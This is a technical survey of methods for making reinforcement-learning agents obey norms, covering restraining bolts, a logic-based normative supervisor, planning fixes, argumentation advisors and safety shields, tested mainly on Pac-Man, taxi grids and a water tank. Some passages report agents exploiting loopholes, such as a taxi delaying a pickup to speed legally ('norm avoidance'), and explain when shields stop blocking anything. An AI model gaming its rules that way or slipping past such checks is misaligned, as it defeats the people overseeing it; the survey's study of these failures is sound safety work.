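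Neufeld and colleagues think PPO probably found it harder to tell the ghosts apart with the features they had chosen, but that can't be the whole explanation. Under HungryVegetarian, PPO had the same features and ate the blue ghost 1.79 times per game but the orange one only 0.40 times, so it could distinguish them fairly well. Perhaps the penalties for Vegetarian were high enough to make an uncertain agent avoid both ghosts. Whatever the reason, the exception carried over less reliably than the ban.

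### Learning from the screen

The experiments with images changed what the agent observed, but the labels and automaton states still came directly from the game. The experiments therefore did not test whether the bolt can recognise ghosts.

With DQN, the agent learned the ban on eating ghosts even better from images than from features, with 0.0009 violations per game. Under Vegetarian, it ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, about twice as many as before. The researchers point out that both ghosts turn very pale when Pac-Man can eat them, which makes their colours hard to tell apart. Converting the images to greyscale probably made this harder. Under Hungry, the agent broke the duty in 14% of games but won only 65%. In the best trial, it won 86%.

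For the other three norm bases, training on images did not produce any policies that worked well. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a mistake and its penalty. To fulfil the duty to eat, Pac-Man has to reach a power pellet and catch a ghost in time. If it doesn't, the penalty comes only when it eats the food pellet that brings its score to 100. Eating that pellet is not itself wrong, and the algorithm may have to trace the penalty back to a wrong turn many steps earlier. If an agent eats a ghost by chance, however, it is penalised immediately and benefits only later, when it avoids another penalty.

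The researchers want to try potential-based reward shaping, which would give part of the penalty early, much as the original bolt does with its rewards. They expect they would first need to adapt the technique to norms. One obstacle is that the automaton for the duty to eat stays in the same "in force" state whether Pac-Man is far from a power pellet or about to catch a ghost, so the state alone doesn't show whether Pac-Man is making progress.

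### Comparison with planning methods

Only two earlier methods had applied comparable norms to deep learning agents in this game. Policy fixes, which Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for agents with a Q-table, plan a few steps ahead and replace actions that would lead to violations. OFTEN-DEEPRL, by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, builds such fixes into the training of a deep learning agent. Both need a hand-written model of the game. Neufeld and colleagues compared their results with the figures that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had published:

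| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Bolt with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The bolt is clearly better on Vegan. On Vegetarian, the PPO version of the bolt has the fewest violations and the DQN version has the highest score, but OFTEN-DEEPRL comes close to the best result on both measures, which neither version of the bolt does. The bolt also had more training steps, though each step takes much longer with the planning methods. The bolt's main advantages are that it needs no model of the game and can handle norms with deadlines, while the other two methods only handle maintenance obligations.

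### One maze

Neufeld and colleagues trained and tested all of these Pac-Man agents in the same maze. They didn't move a trained policy or a set of penalties to another maze, so the study cannot show whether the norms would still work in a different environment.

Even the formulas depend partly on the maze. A step onto a food pellet gains nine points, so Pac-Man passes 100 with its twelfth pellet. If the nearest power pellet were behind more food than that, Pac-Man would have to stand still and lose points before eating more, or it would miss the deadline. The ban covers only a blue ghost and an orange ghost, so in a maze with four ghosts, the automaton would not detect Pac-Man eating either of the other two.

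Adam and Eiter tested the vegan norm in two larger mazes, one with two ghosts and one with four. When their method planned six steps ahead, Pac-Man ate about 0.02 ghosts per game in the first maze and 0.03 in the second, compared with 1.65 and 2.28 without the norm. The rates with the norm are far below the 0.19 for policy fixes in the small maze, where ghosts are harder to avoid, so the ranking of the methods might also change in another maze.

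*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a different game on how well trained policies transfer to new places. In its grid world, an agent runs errands in places such as a café or a library and must follow an arbitrary norm, such as not leaving through the bottom door. For each of 50 norms, they trained a DQN in the café for a million steps, with a penalty of 20 points per violation, and then tested it without further training. Depending on the type of network, the agents finished the errand without a violation in 8% or 12.7% of the test runs in the café, and in 2% of those in places they had never seen.

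The drop is hard to interpret because the agents had barely learned the norms. In theory the penalty was large enough, since a single violation cancels the reward for the whole errand. But one network completed every errand when there were no penalties for violations or collisions, and with both penalties its average task completion in the café was only 10.7%.

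## The normative supervisor: checking each action against a rule base

Before each action, the normative supervisor removes the options that would break a norm and lets the agent's already learned policy choose among the rest. Unlike the restraining bolt, it needs no penalties or retraining. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues presented the first version in 2021 in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and Neufeld and colleagues extended it a year later. They tested both versions on Pac-Man.

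### The loop

The supervisor sits between the program that tracks the game and the policy. Every step of the game goes through the same loop:

1. A translator turns the current state into facts, such as "Pac-Man is at (2, 3)", and adds the rules of the norm base.
2. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which of the possible actions are obligatory or forbidden.
3. The supervisor deletes the forbidden actions from the list. If nothing is left, it offers the least bad actions instead.
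4. The policy picks the action with the highest Q-value from the list.

Whenever no compliant action exists, the supervisor also saves a report with the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts.

The supervisor works out the current obligations from scratch at every step and, unlike a bolt, contains no norm automaton. A past event therefore affects the obligations only if the translator keeps a fact about it.

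### Rules that can give way

The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, where "defeasible" means that other rules can override a conclusion. A strict rule has no exceptions, while a defeasible rule holds unless something stronger opposes it. A defeater can only block another rule's conclusion, which makes it suitable for permissions. The prover can derive an obligation only if the conditions of a rule for it hold and every rule for the opposite either has a condition that fails or is overridden by a stronger rule.

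Some of the rules are definitions rather than obligations. The norm base forbids eating ghosts, but Pac-Man's only actions are to go north, south, east or west, or to stop. Extra rules therefore have to define when a move counts as eating a ghost.

Suppose Pac-Man stands at (2, 3), and a scared ghost, which Pac-Man could eat, is two cells to the north at (2, 5). Neufeld and colleagues translate this situation as follows:

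- **Facts:** Pac-Man is at (2, 3), a ghost is at (2, 5), and the ghost is scared.
- **Range rule (strict):** if Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a ghost is at (2, 5), the ghost is in north range.
- **Vegan rule (defeasible):** Pac-Man ought not to eat the ghost.
- **Link rule (defeasible):** if the ghost is scared and in north range, and Pac-Man ought not to eat it, Pac-Man ought not to go north.

"In north range" means that the ghost is within one step of the cell Pac-Man would enter by going north. The ghost may go elsewhere, but the supervisor treats as forbidden any move that could end in eating a ghost. The prover derives from the range rule that the ghost is in north range. Nothing opposes the vegan rule, so the ban on eating the ghost holds. All the conditions of the link rule are true, so the prover concludes that Pac-Man must not go north. No rule excludes the other four actions, so they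 stay on the list.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested an exception that allows Pac-Man to eat more ghosts once it has eaten one. They wrote it as a defeater that depends on the fact "violated", which the translator keeps for the rest of the game after the first violation. The defeater blocks the vegan rule, so the link rule lacks one of its conditions and going north is allowed again, even though the link rule is unchanged.

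Priorities settle direct conflicts. If the norm base also contained a duty to eat ghosts, the duty and the ban would block each other, so the prover would derive neither. If the duty had priority, the prover would derive it.

### The least bad action

When every action breaks a norm, the supervisor tests the actions one at a time. For each one, it adds the assumption that Pac-Man ought to take that action and runs the prover again. The action's score is the number of rules that applied minus the number that were overridden. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring action to the policy, or all of them if there is a tie, and the policy then chooses among them.

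Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who dealt with conflicts between commands in the Vedas by preferring the option that conflicts with the fewest others. The score is unweighted, so overriding a rule about litter counts as much as overriding one about killing. It also depends on how the norms are written, because splitting one rule into two can change the count.

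This procedure can handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which the LTL formulas lost. Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They then took a situation from the violation reports in which one scared ghost was directly to the east and another was around a corner to the northwest. Going east, going west and stopping all broke the ban on eating ghosts. With the new rule, going east or west broke two norms and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended only stopping. They had to rewrite the link rules to make this work, and they demonstrated it in this one situation rather than over many games.

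### A thousand games

The maze has 20 by 11 cells, 97 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. The best possible score is 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. Pac-Man learned by a form of Q-learning that calculates each Q-value as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a ghost. One policy, called "safe", came from features that do not distinguish scared ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoids them all. The "hungry" policy came from features that do, and it hunts scared ghosts for points. Each policy trained for 250 games and then played 1,000:

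| Norm base | Policy | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| None | Hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Vegan | Safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.005 / 0.015 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Vegetarian (ban on blue only) | Hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 / 0.79 |
| Vegan until the first violation | Hungry | 91.4% | 1,232 | 0.048 / 0.049 |

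With the vegan norm, the hungry policy won as many games as before and ate 43 ghosts instead of about 1,740. Its score fell by 398 points. The ghosts it no longer ate account for about 340 of those points, and detours probably explain most of the rest.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that Pac-Man can be forced to break the vegan norm only when scared ghosts close in from both sides or when a single ghost blocks a dead end. The dead end appeared only once in the reports from two thousand games. There was also a third way to eat a ghost, which no rule covered. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter the cell of a power pellet together, the game makes the ghost scared and then lets Pac-Man eat it. The ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so the move is legal.

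After finding this in the reports, the researchers added a rule against entering such cells when a ghost is near. The number of blue ghosts the vegetarian Pac-Man ate in 100 games then fell from one to zero. This is weak evidence for the rule, especially since a better-trained Pac-Man ate none in 1,000 games without it. Small tests can also make the supervisor look better than it is. In the 2021 paper's 100 games, Pac-Man ate no ghosts when using the hungry policy with the vegan norm.

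In the last row of the table, Pac-Man may eat freely after its first violation. It broke the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the extra points from permitted ghosts affected what the agent learned and led it into more situations with no compliant action. They suggest withholding rewards that result from a violation. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference between 55 violations and at most 43 is small enough to be chance.

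On a laptop, the prover took an average of 1.1 milliseconds per step and at most 97. Ranking the bad actions took about 46 milliseconds, but the supervisor rarely had to do it. The rule set seldom exceeded 50 rules, and the prover's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set. Even so, Neufeld and colleagues expect the delay to cause problems for agents that must react very quickly or process a lot of data.

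### Punishing instead of correcting

The supervisor can also work during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* describes this mode, in which the agent can take any action but receives a fixed penalty if the prover shows that the action was forbidden. The agent keeps separate estimates for the task and the penalties. When it chooses an action, it either adds the two estimates, with a weight on the penalties, or ranks the norms strictly above the task. The agent learns a new policy during this training, whereas correction at run time leaves its policy unchanged.

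The paper proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best. Doubling the penalty doubles every policy's total penalty, so their ranking stays the same. But if the agent adds its two estimates, a smaller penalty needs a larger weight for the norm to outweigh the task.

The experiments compared both modes in a tiny maze of 5 by 3 cells with one ghost, and in a larger maze with two:

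| Agent | Small maze: won | Small maze: score | Small maze: ghosts | Large maze: won | Large maze: score | Large maze: ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
| Correction at run time | 46.6% | 25 | 0 | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |

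In the small maze, correction alone stopped Pac-Man from eating the ghost but made it play badly, because its policy relied on eating the ghost and had not learned a good alternative. Training with penalties improved the policy, but Pac-Man still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the two worked best, since training improved the policy and the supervisor corrected the remaining mistakes. The strict ranking and the weighted sum gave identical results in this maze. In the large maze, Pac-Man avoided violations under the strict ranking by standing still, so the figures for that maze are from the weighted sum.

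Another test changed the norm to permit Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost. With the supervisor correcting its actions, the existing agent immediately ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent trained with penalties kept avoiding both, even after training under the new norm. One of its features counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour, so it could not learn a rule that depended on colour. With a separate count for each colour, it ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones. A correcting supervisor can therefore enforce a distinction that the agent's features don't capture, as long as the translator has access to that distinction.

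The fixed penalty has a drawback with contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent ought to do A and, failing that, B. Since it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do A forbids every other action, including B. The agent therefore gets the same penalty for B as for a worse action. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a version of the framework that returns the number of violations in the latest step. An agent that learns from this number can prefer one violation to two, provided that the rule base registers both.

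### What another agent or game would need

The rule base contains no references to points or Q-values, so a developer can attach it to another agent unchanged. The tests of Neufeld and colleagues support this, although all their agents played the same game. In 1,000 games per agent, the vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts eaten from 14 to 3 for a player that moved at random, from 67 to 20 for the safe policy, and from about 1,740 to 43 for the hungry policy. The rule base improved compliance for all three, but the small maze shows that an agent may not play well with it attached.

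Changing the task reward doesn't affect the check either. If eating a ghost earned 2,000 points instead of 200, the supervisor would still delete the move. But a new policy trained on those points might chase ghosts more often and end up in more situations where every move breaks the norm.

The translation is much harder to reuse. The range rule assumes that a ghost moves one cell per turn. If ghosts could move two cells, the supervisor would allow moves that end in eating a ghost. Each of Pac-Man's five actions has its own link rule, so a player that could also move diagonally would need more of them. Without them, a diagonal step into a scared ghost would be legal, because the supervisor permits whatever no rule forbids. Some rules also depend on the maze. The rule against dangerous cells lists their coordinates, which wouldn't apply in another maze.

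Writing the norms in layers lets a designer reuse part of the rule base in a new environment. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* starts from a duty to be benevolent. Further rules state that eating a person is not benevolent, that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and that moving into a scared ghost's cell counts as eating it. A designer could copy the duty to a delivery robot but would have to replace the rules about ghosts. Copying the duty alone does not preserve the norm, because the lower rules determine which actions the duty excludes.

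### Legal steps into a trap

The supervisor checks one step at a time, so it can permit a series of legal moves that leads to a forced violation. For example, suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost three cells away on either side. It may stand still, even after both ghosts come one cell closer, although it may then no longer move toward either. If they come closer again, every action might end in eating a ghost. Pac-Man could have prevented this by staying out of the corridor, but entering it was legal too. The ghosts might still turn back, and their fear wears off, but Pac-Man can no longer get out by itself.

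Alcaraz makes the same criticism of the 2021 design and adds that its agent has not learned to predict the violations that follow from an illegal action. When every available action is illegal, the agent may therefore pick one that leads to more violations later.

One remedy is to forbid the situations that lead to traps. Neufeld and colleagues tried this by treating the cells with power pellets as dangerous, since ghosts become scared only when Pac-Man eats a pellet. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games. The forbidden cells created new dead ends where ghosts could catch it. The policy also didn't account for the ban, so it kept recommending moves through forbidden cells. When the supervisor deleted such a move, the next best one was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could stand in front of the cell until a ghost arrived. When the researchers declared whole regions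 around the pellets dangerous, Pac-Man could not reach all the food and lost every game.

### Planning with a model of the game

Adam and Eiter designed their policy fixes for norms that appear after training, when there may be no time to retrain. Their method plans several steps ahead and uses answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem as facts, rules and constraints, and a solver searches for the solution with the lowest total penalty.

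Here the program contains the norms and an abstract, hand-written model of the game. If the policy's next actions comply, nothing changes. If they would lead to a violation, the solver leaves the policy itself unchanged and looks for another sequence of actions, starting with a short horizon and gradually extending it. Among the compliant plans, it chooses those closest to the policy's preferences. If every plan breaks a norm, it minimises the penalty for the violations.

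With a horizon of a few steps, such a planner can detect the corridor before Pac-Man enters it, but it can still miss a longer trap. The computation grows quickly as the horizon gets longer. With five actions, there are 15,625 possible six-step sequences, even before counting the ghosts' moves.

*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) brings this kind of planning into the training of a neural network. The agent can learn from the corrections and doesn't have to depend on an emergency plan each time, but the method no longer leaves the agent unchanged.

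Both planning methods are limited to maintenance obligations, such as never eating a ghost, which a planner can check at every step within its horizon. A duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 is harder because the deadline may lie beyond the horizon. Until the deadline falls within it, the planner rates wasting time no worse than heading for a power pellet.

Moving the norms also requires adapting the models. A new maze may require only new facts about the walls, but ghosts that behave differently require new rules, and a different game requires a new model. A planner with an outdated model can approve a plan that ends in a violation. The original supervisor needs far less modelling because its range rule covers only the next step.

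Neufeld et al. (2026) have also rebuilt the supervisor with answer set programming, aiming to explain its decisions. They describe the earlier version as less expressive and less explainable.

### Deciding which norms apply by argument

So far, a single norm base has determined what counts as a violation. Alcaraz addresses the problem that the people affected by an agent may disagree about when a norm applies. His system, π-NoCCHIO, combines a learning agent, in the role of Pinocchio, with an advisor modelled on Jiminy Cricket. The advisor represents each stakeholder as a set of arguments, each with the conditions under which it applies.

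One example is an autonomous taxi subject to a ban on stopping on the road. The taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis may stop to pick up passengers, which attacks the ban. The police model contains the argument that there is a parking space nearby, which attacks the taxi exception. When the taxi stops on the road next to a nearly empty car park, all three arguments apply. The advisor accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the remaining ones. It accepts the parking argument and rejects the taxi exception, which restores the ban. The taxi has stopped, so the advisor reports a violation. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders can determine which one is accepted.

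The advisor evaluates only what has already happened, and only during training. Like the agents trained with penalties, the taxi learns separate estimates for reward and violations. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it picks the one with the highest expected reward. In an example by Alcaraz, stopping on the road is expected to earn 100 points with one violation, and driving at 70 km/h in a 50 zone 80 points with one violation. Driving at 50 is expected to earn 60 points and driving at 30 to earn 40, both without a violation, so the taxi drives at 50. A tolerant version also considers actions whose expected violations are within a fixed margin of the minimum.

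Alcaraz tested the system on a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi had to collect a passenger and reach a building without driving on the pavement, speeding, or stopping illegally. After two million training steps, it earned 77 of a possible 79 points without a violation. In a variant with different rewards, it earned all 140.5 points, again without a violation. When the road layout made a short cut across the pavement attractive, the strict version of the agent stayed on the road, while the tolerant version took the short cut and accepted one violation.

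In the variant with different rewards, the taxi also exploited a loophole by delaying the pickup until evening and then driving fast. The rules allowed speeding in the evening with a passenger on board, because the passenger might be late, and the taxi no longer lost points for waiting before the pickup. Alcaraz calls this behavior norm avoidance. The advisor recorded no violation, and a supervisor that checked each action against the same rules would have permitted every step.

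After training, the advisor can be removed, which keeps the stakeholders' arguments private and saves computing time. However, nobody can then add a norm without retraining the agent. An operator can only switch existing norms on or off, and only if the agent was trained with such switches. Alcaraz tested this by cancelling the exception to the speed limit at random in 10% of cases, and the taxi learned to slow down when the exception was cancelled. His experiments, all on small taxi grids, compared only the strict and tolerant versions of his own agent. He did not test a trained taxi on a grid it had not been trained on.

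## Shields computed from rules and a model of the environment

For a basic shield, an algorithm uses a model of the environment to find, before the agent starts, every situation from which a violation could become unavoidable. The shield then keeps the agent out of those situations, however many steps ahead the violation lies. By comparison, a supervisor that checks one step at a time can let Pac-Man walk into a trap, and a planner that looks six steps ahead can miss a longer one. The algorithm doesn't use the task reward, and the only information it needs about the agent is its set of actions, so one shield can work for many agents. The shield's guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the environment is.

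### Solving a game in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields from earlier work on reactive computer systems to learning agents. In its main example, an agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The agent has to learn to save energy by trial and error, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

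The shield comes from two automata. The safety automaton expresses the rule and has an error state for violations. It can only express safety properties, which are rules whose violation always shows after finitely many steps. "The tank never runs dry" is a safety property, but "Someone will clean the tank eventually" is not, because it could still come true later. Adding a deadline makes such a rule a safety property, so a shield can enforce the merchant's duty to reach the market before sunset.

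The second automaton is an abstraction of the environment that describes how the water level can change. It needs no probabilities and can leave out whatever doesn't matter for the rule, such as the heater, but it must include every way the water level can actually change.

The algorithm combines the two automata into a game. In each round, the environment player picks the next labels and the system player picks an action. The system player loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state. The winning region contains all the states from which the system player can avoid losing indefinitely, whatever the environment player does. As Könighofer and colleagues explain, the algorithm finds this region by working backwards. It starts a list with the error states, then keeps adding any state where every available action could lead to a state on the list, until the list stops growing. The remaining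 states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game inside it.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow would bring the level to 94 + 3 × 2 = 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since closing it at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later. Both limits come from combining the rule with the flow rates; neither appears in the rule itself.

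Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no shielded agent can break the rule if the abstraction is correct. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield that replaces the agent's unsafe choices, rather than removing unsafe actions beforehand, works with any learning algorithm. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield can substitute the highest-ranked safe one.

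When a shield replaces an action during training, the designer must decide which reward to assign to the action the agent originally chose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the agent for the unsafe choice or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. If the agent gets the replacement's reward, it has no reason to avoid unsafe choices, because the shield turns them into safe ones. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe choices either. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, and anyone who copies the policy without it loses the safety guarantee.

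The proof that learning still converges also generally requires the agent to see the shield's internal state along with its own, much as an agent with a restraining bolt has to see the automaton states. The agent can do without the shield's state only if the rules are simple ones about the present state and the labels reveal which state the abstraction is in.

### Setting a risk limit

The tank's shield treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one. In a windy or slippery place, such a shield may block almost everything. A probabilistic shield therefore uses a Markov decision process as its model and accepts a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

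risk(s, a) = the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

where V(s′) is the probability of a violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible from s′ on. The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a chosen limit.

Suppose a robot has to cross a three-step ledge, cannot turn back, and has a 0.1 chance of slipping off at each step. Its probability of crossing safely is 0.9³ = 0.729, so stepping onto the ledge has a risk of 0.271. A shield with a risk limit of 0.3 allows the first step. If the ledge were one step longer, the risk would be 0.344 and the shield would block that step.

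Accepting some risk can make the agent more useful. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone with shields that looked 20 steps ahead, in a grid where wind had a 5% probability of pushing it off course. With a risk limit of 0, the drone flew around the buildings and earned a lower reward. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between them, keeping slightly farther from the walls, and learned faster than with no shield.

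But limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole journey. Suppose the robot can climb down from the ledge after any step. The formula assumes that it will do so right after the next step, so it calculates a risk of only 0.1 each time. This is below the limit of 0.3, so the shield never blocks a step, even though a robot that walks ten steps falls with a probability of 0.65. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same problem and accept it. The alternative they consider, which counts risks the agent has already survived, tends to be overcautious and hard to compute.

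Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that the problem is not limited to this formula. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy alone. In their proof, a coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with a harmless door and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to be fatal. When the agent tries to take the fatal door in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right room. A shield that allows the fatal door in both rooms therefore can't guarantee the limit, and one that blocks it in either room interferes with a safe policy.

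Ordinary probabilistic shields also failed in their experiments. In a power-management task, an agent that ignored safety had a risk of 0.479. With a limit of 0.01, a common type of shield allowed everything the agent did, so the risk did not change.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that prioritize the guarantee. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's choices. They allow a logged choice if even the riskiest policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. An online version does this after every episode, so it blocks a new choice at least once before allowing it. In a delivery task with 1,859 states, the online shield handled about 700 queries per second and used 432 MB of additional memory, compared with 2,700 queries per second and 2 MB for the basic shield.

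*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty in another way. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the limit. Each time it acts, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, cannot exceed the current budget. For example, before the coin toss, the agent could assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. These budgets give the shield information about where the agent plans to take its risk, which the shields in Heck and colleagues' theorem lack.

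On the ledge with exits, a robot with a budget of 0.3 has 0.222 left after the first step, 0.136 after the second and 0.040 after the third. A fourth step would need 0.1, so the shield no longer lets the robot take it with probability 1. The limit now holds for the whole journey, but the learning problem includes budgets as well as actions, so the agent's design has to change partly. The implementation simplifies this by setting the budgets with a fixed rule, which makes the shield more cautious than necessary.

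### Masks that depend on the past

A designer can also write the filter directly. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that gives each action a formula in a temporal logic that refers only to the past and present. The agent can choose an action if and only if that action's formula is true, so the filter can depend on earlier events that the agent's present state doesn't show.

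Like a shield, the method removes actions and involves no penalties, but it can also read features of the world other than those the agent learns from, as the original restraining bolt can. An earlier version was called "preemptive restraining bolts", after the workshop paper of that name by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues. In the talk *Pure Past Action Masking*, Alechina (2023) used both "shield" and "restraining bolt" for an automaton that intercepts unsafe actions. That automaton differs from the bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues, which only adds reward.

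Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent trained with such masks can learn any optimal policy that satisfies the constraints, and that the masks are as expressive as shields. Whoever writes the formula for a mask still needs a model of the environment, even though checking the formula against the past doesn't require one. For the water tank, the formula for opening the valve could require that the level is at most 93 litres and that the valve was closed during the last three seconds. The 93-litre limit depends on an inflow of at most 2 litres per second. If the inlet delivered 3 litres per second, the limit would have to be 90. The mask therefore becomes outdated when the model does, and the formula doesn't show where the number came from.

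Masks are easier to move when the rule concerns only past events. For example, the rule "Do not cut a tree before you have bought a permit" contains no flow rates or distances, so it works on any map where the labels are correct and the agent's cutting action has the same name.

### Other tasks and other agents

Neither the game nor the risk formula includes the task reward or the learning algorithm. If the price of wood doubles, a shield against cutting trees blocks the same actions as before, whereas a restraining bolt's penalty may become too small. Alshiekh and colleagues used their water-tank shield with both Q-learning and Sarsa, and each found an optimal policy much sooner with the shield than without it. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, they treated a deep Q-network that learned from screen images as a black box, while the shield read depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers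 directly from the simulator. The network scored about as well as before and no longer broke the rules against running out of oxygen before surfacing and surfacing early without a diver.

Heck and colleagues provide the clearest figures on a change of agent or reward. Their "greedy" agent maximised the original reward, their "timid" agent had trained with a modified reward that favoured safe choices, and their third agent acted at random. The table gives the results for the delivery drone in the smaller of their two grids. The basic shield, which allows only the safest actions, was the same for all three agents:

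| Agent | Risk without a shield | Risk with the basic shield | Choices the basic shield allowed | Risk with a shield built from the log (limit 0.05) | Choices that shield allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.240 | 0 | 20.7% | 0.050 | 25.9% |
| Timid | 0.014 | 0 | 55.4% | 0.011 | 85.5% |
| Random | 0.962 | 0 | 72.2% | 0 | 72.2% |

Compliance carried over completely, but how often the shield interfered varied widely. It overruled about four in five of the greedy agent's choices. In another environment, a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, it allowed only 2% of them. An agent that must act so differently from its policy may comply but be useless until it retrains with the shield.

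The shields built from logs don't transfer as fully. Their guarantee covers every policy, so a designer could safely give the greedy agent's shield to another agent. But that shield has learned to allow what the greedy agent tends to do, so an agent that behaves differently would gain little from the additional permissions.

Changing what the agent can observe or do requires more work. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes a function by hand that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. If a camera replaces grid coordinates, the user has to write a new function. If the agent gets a new action, such as jumping, the model has to describe its effects before the shield can evaluate it. They also provide a set of grid worlds for which their software generates the model automatically, so no translation is necessary. Outside such worlds, they consider building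 the model a "formidable challenge".

### When the dynamics change

Suppose someone moves the robot and its shield to a wetter ledge, again three steps long and with no way back, where the chance of slipping is 0.2 per step. The robot's probability of falling is now 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, well above the limit of 0.3. But the shield still uses the stored risk of 0.271, so it lets the robot onto the ledge. The formula, the automaton and the labels are still correct. Even a slip chance of 0.113 would put the risk above the limit.

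The change is also hard to notice, since the robot could slip under the old model too. In ten steps, it would slip twice on average instead of once, which is weak evidence of a change.

A shield without probabilities can detect some changes in its environment, but the standard construction handles them badly. Alshiekh and colleagues count every run that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the system player, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. In the tank example, they merge these runs into one "paradise state", from which the system player always wins. Suppose the inlet delivers 3 litres per second, more than the abstraction allows, and the shield reads the exact water level. The first time the level rises by 3 litres in a second, the shield enters the paradise state and allows every action from then on. A designer who plans to reuse a shield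 should treat entry into this state as an alarm and have the system switch to a safe default.

Computing a new shield can be quick once a new model is available. Alshiekh and colleagues took at most two seconds in their grid worlds, and Heck and colleagues took less than a second to compute the minimum risks for a model with 87,000 states. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more. In a new environment, the first obstacle is finding the correct probabilities.

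**Robust shields.** Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each transition probability with a set of possible values. Their shield guarantees that the limit holds even if an adversary picks the worst value at every step. They obtain the sets by sampling each action in each state many times in a simulator and computing an interval for each probability. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% confidence, every one of them contains its true value. If all the intervals do, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit in the true environment.

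For the ledge, the shield would have to show that the chance of slipping is at most 0.112. With the same type of interval and a true slip chance of 0.1, this takes more than 2,600 sampled steps. Sampling also cannot rule out an event that has never occurred. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

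The experiments covered media streaming, a grid with bombs, and a Pac-Man game with one ghost. The 28 free cells of the Pac-Man maze allow up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins, but coins don't matter for avoiding the ghost. Leaving them out reduced the shield's model to 4,624 states. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. At 20,000, Pac-Man would require over 92 million samples even with only one action per state.

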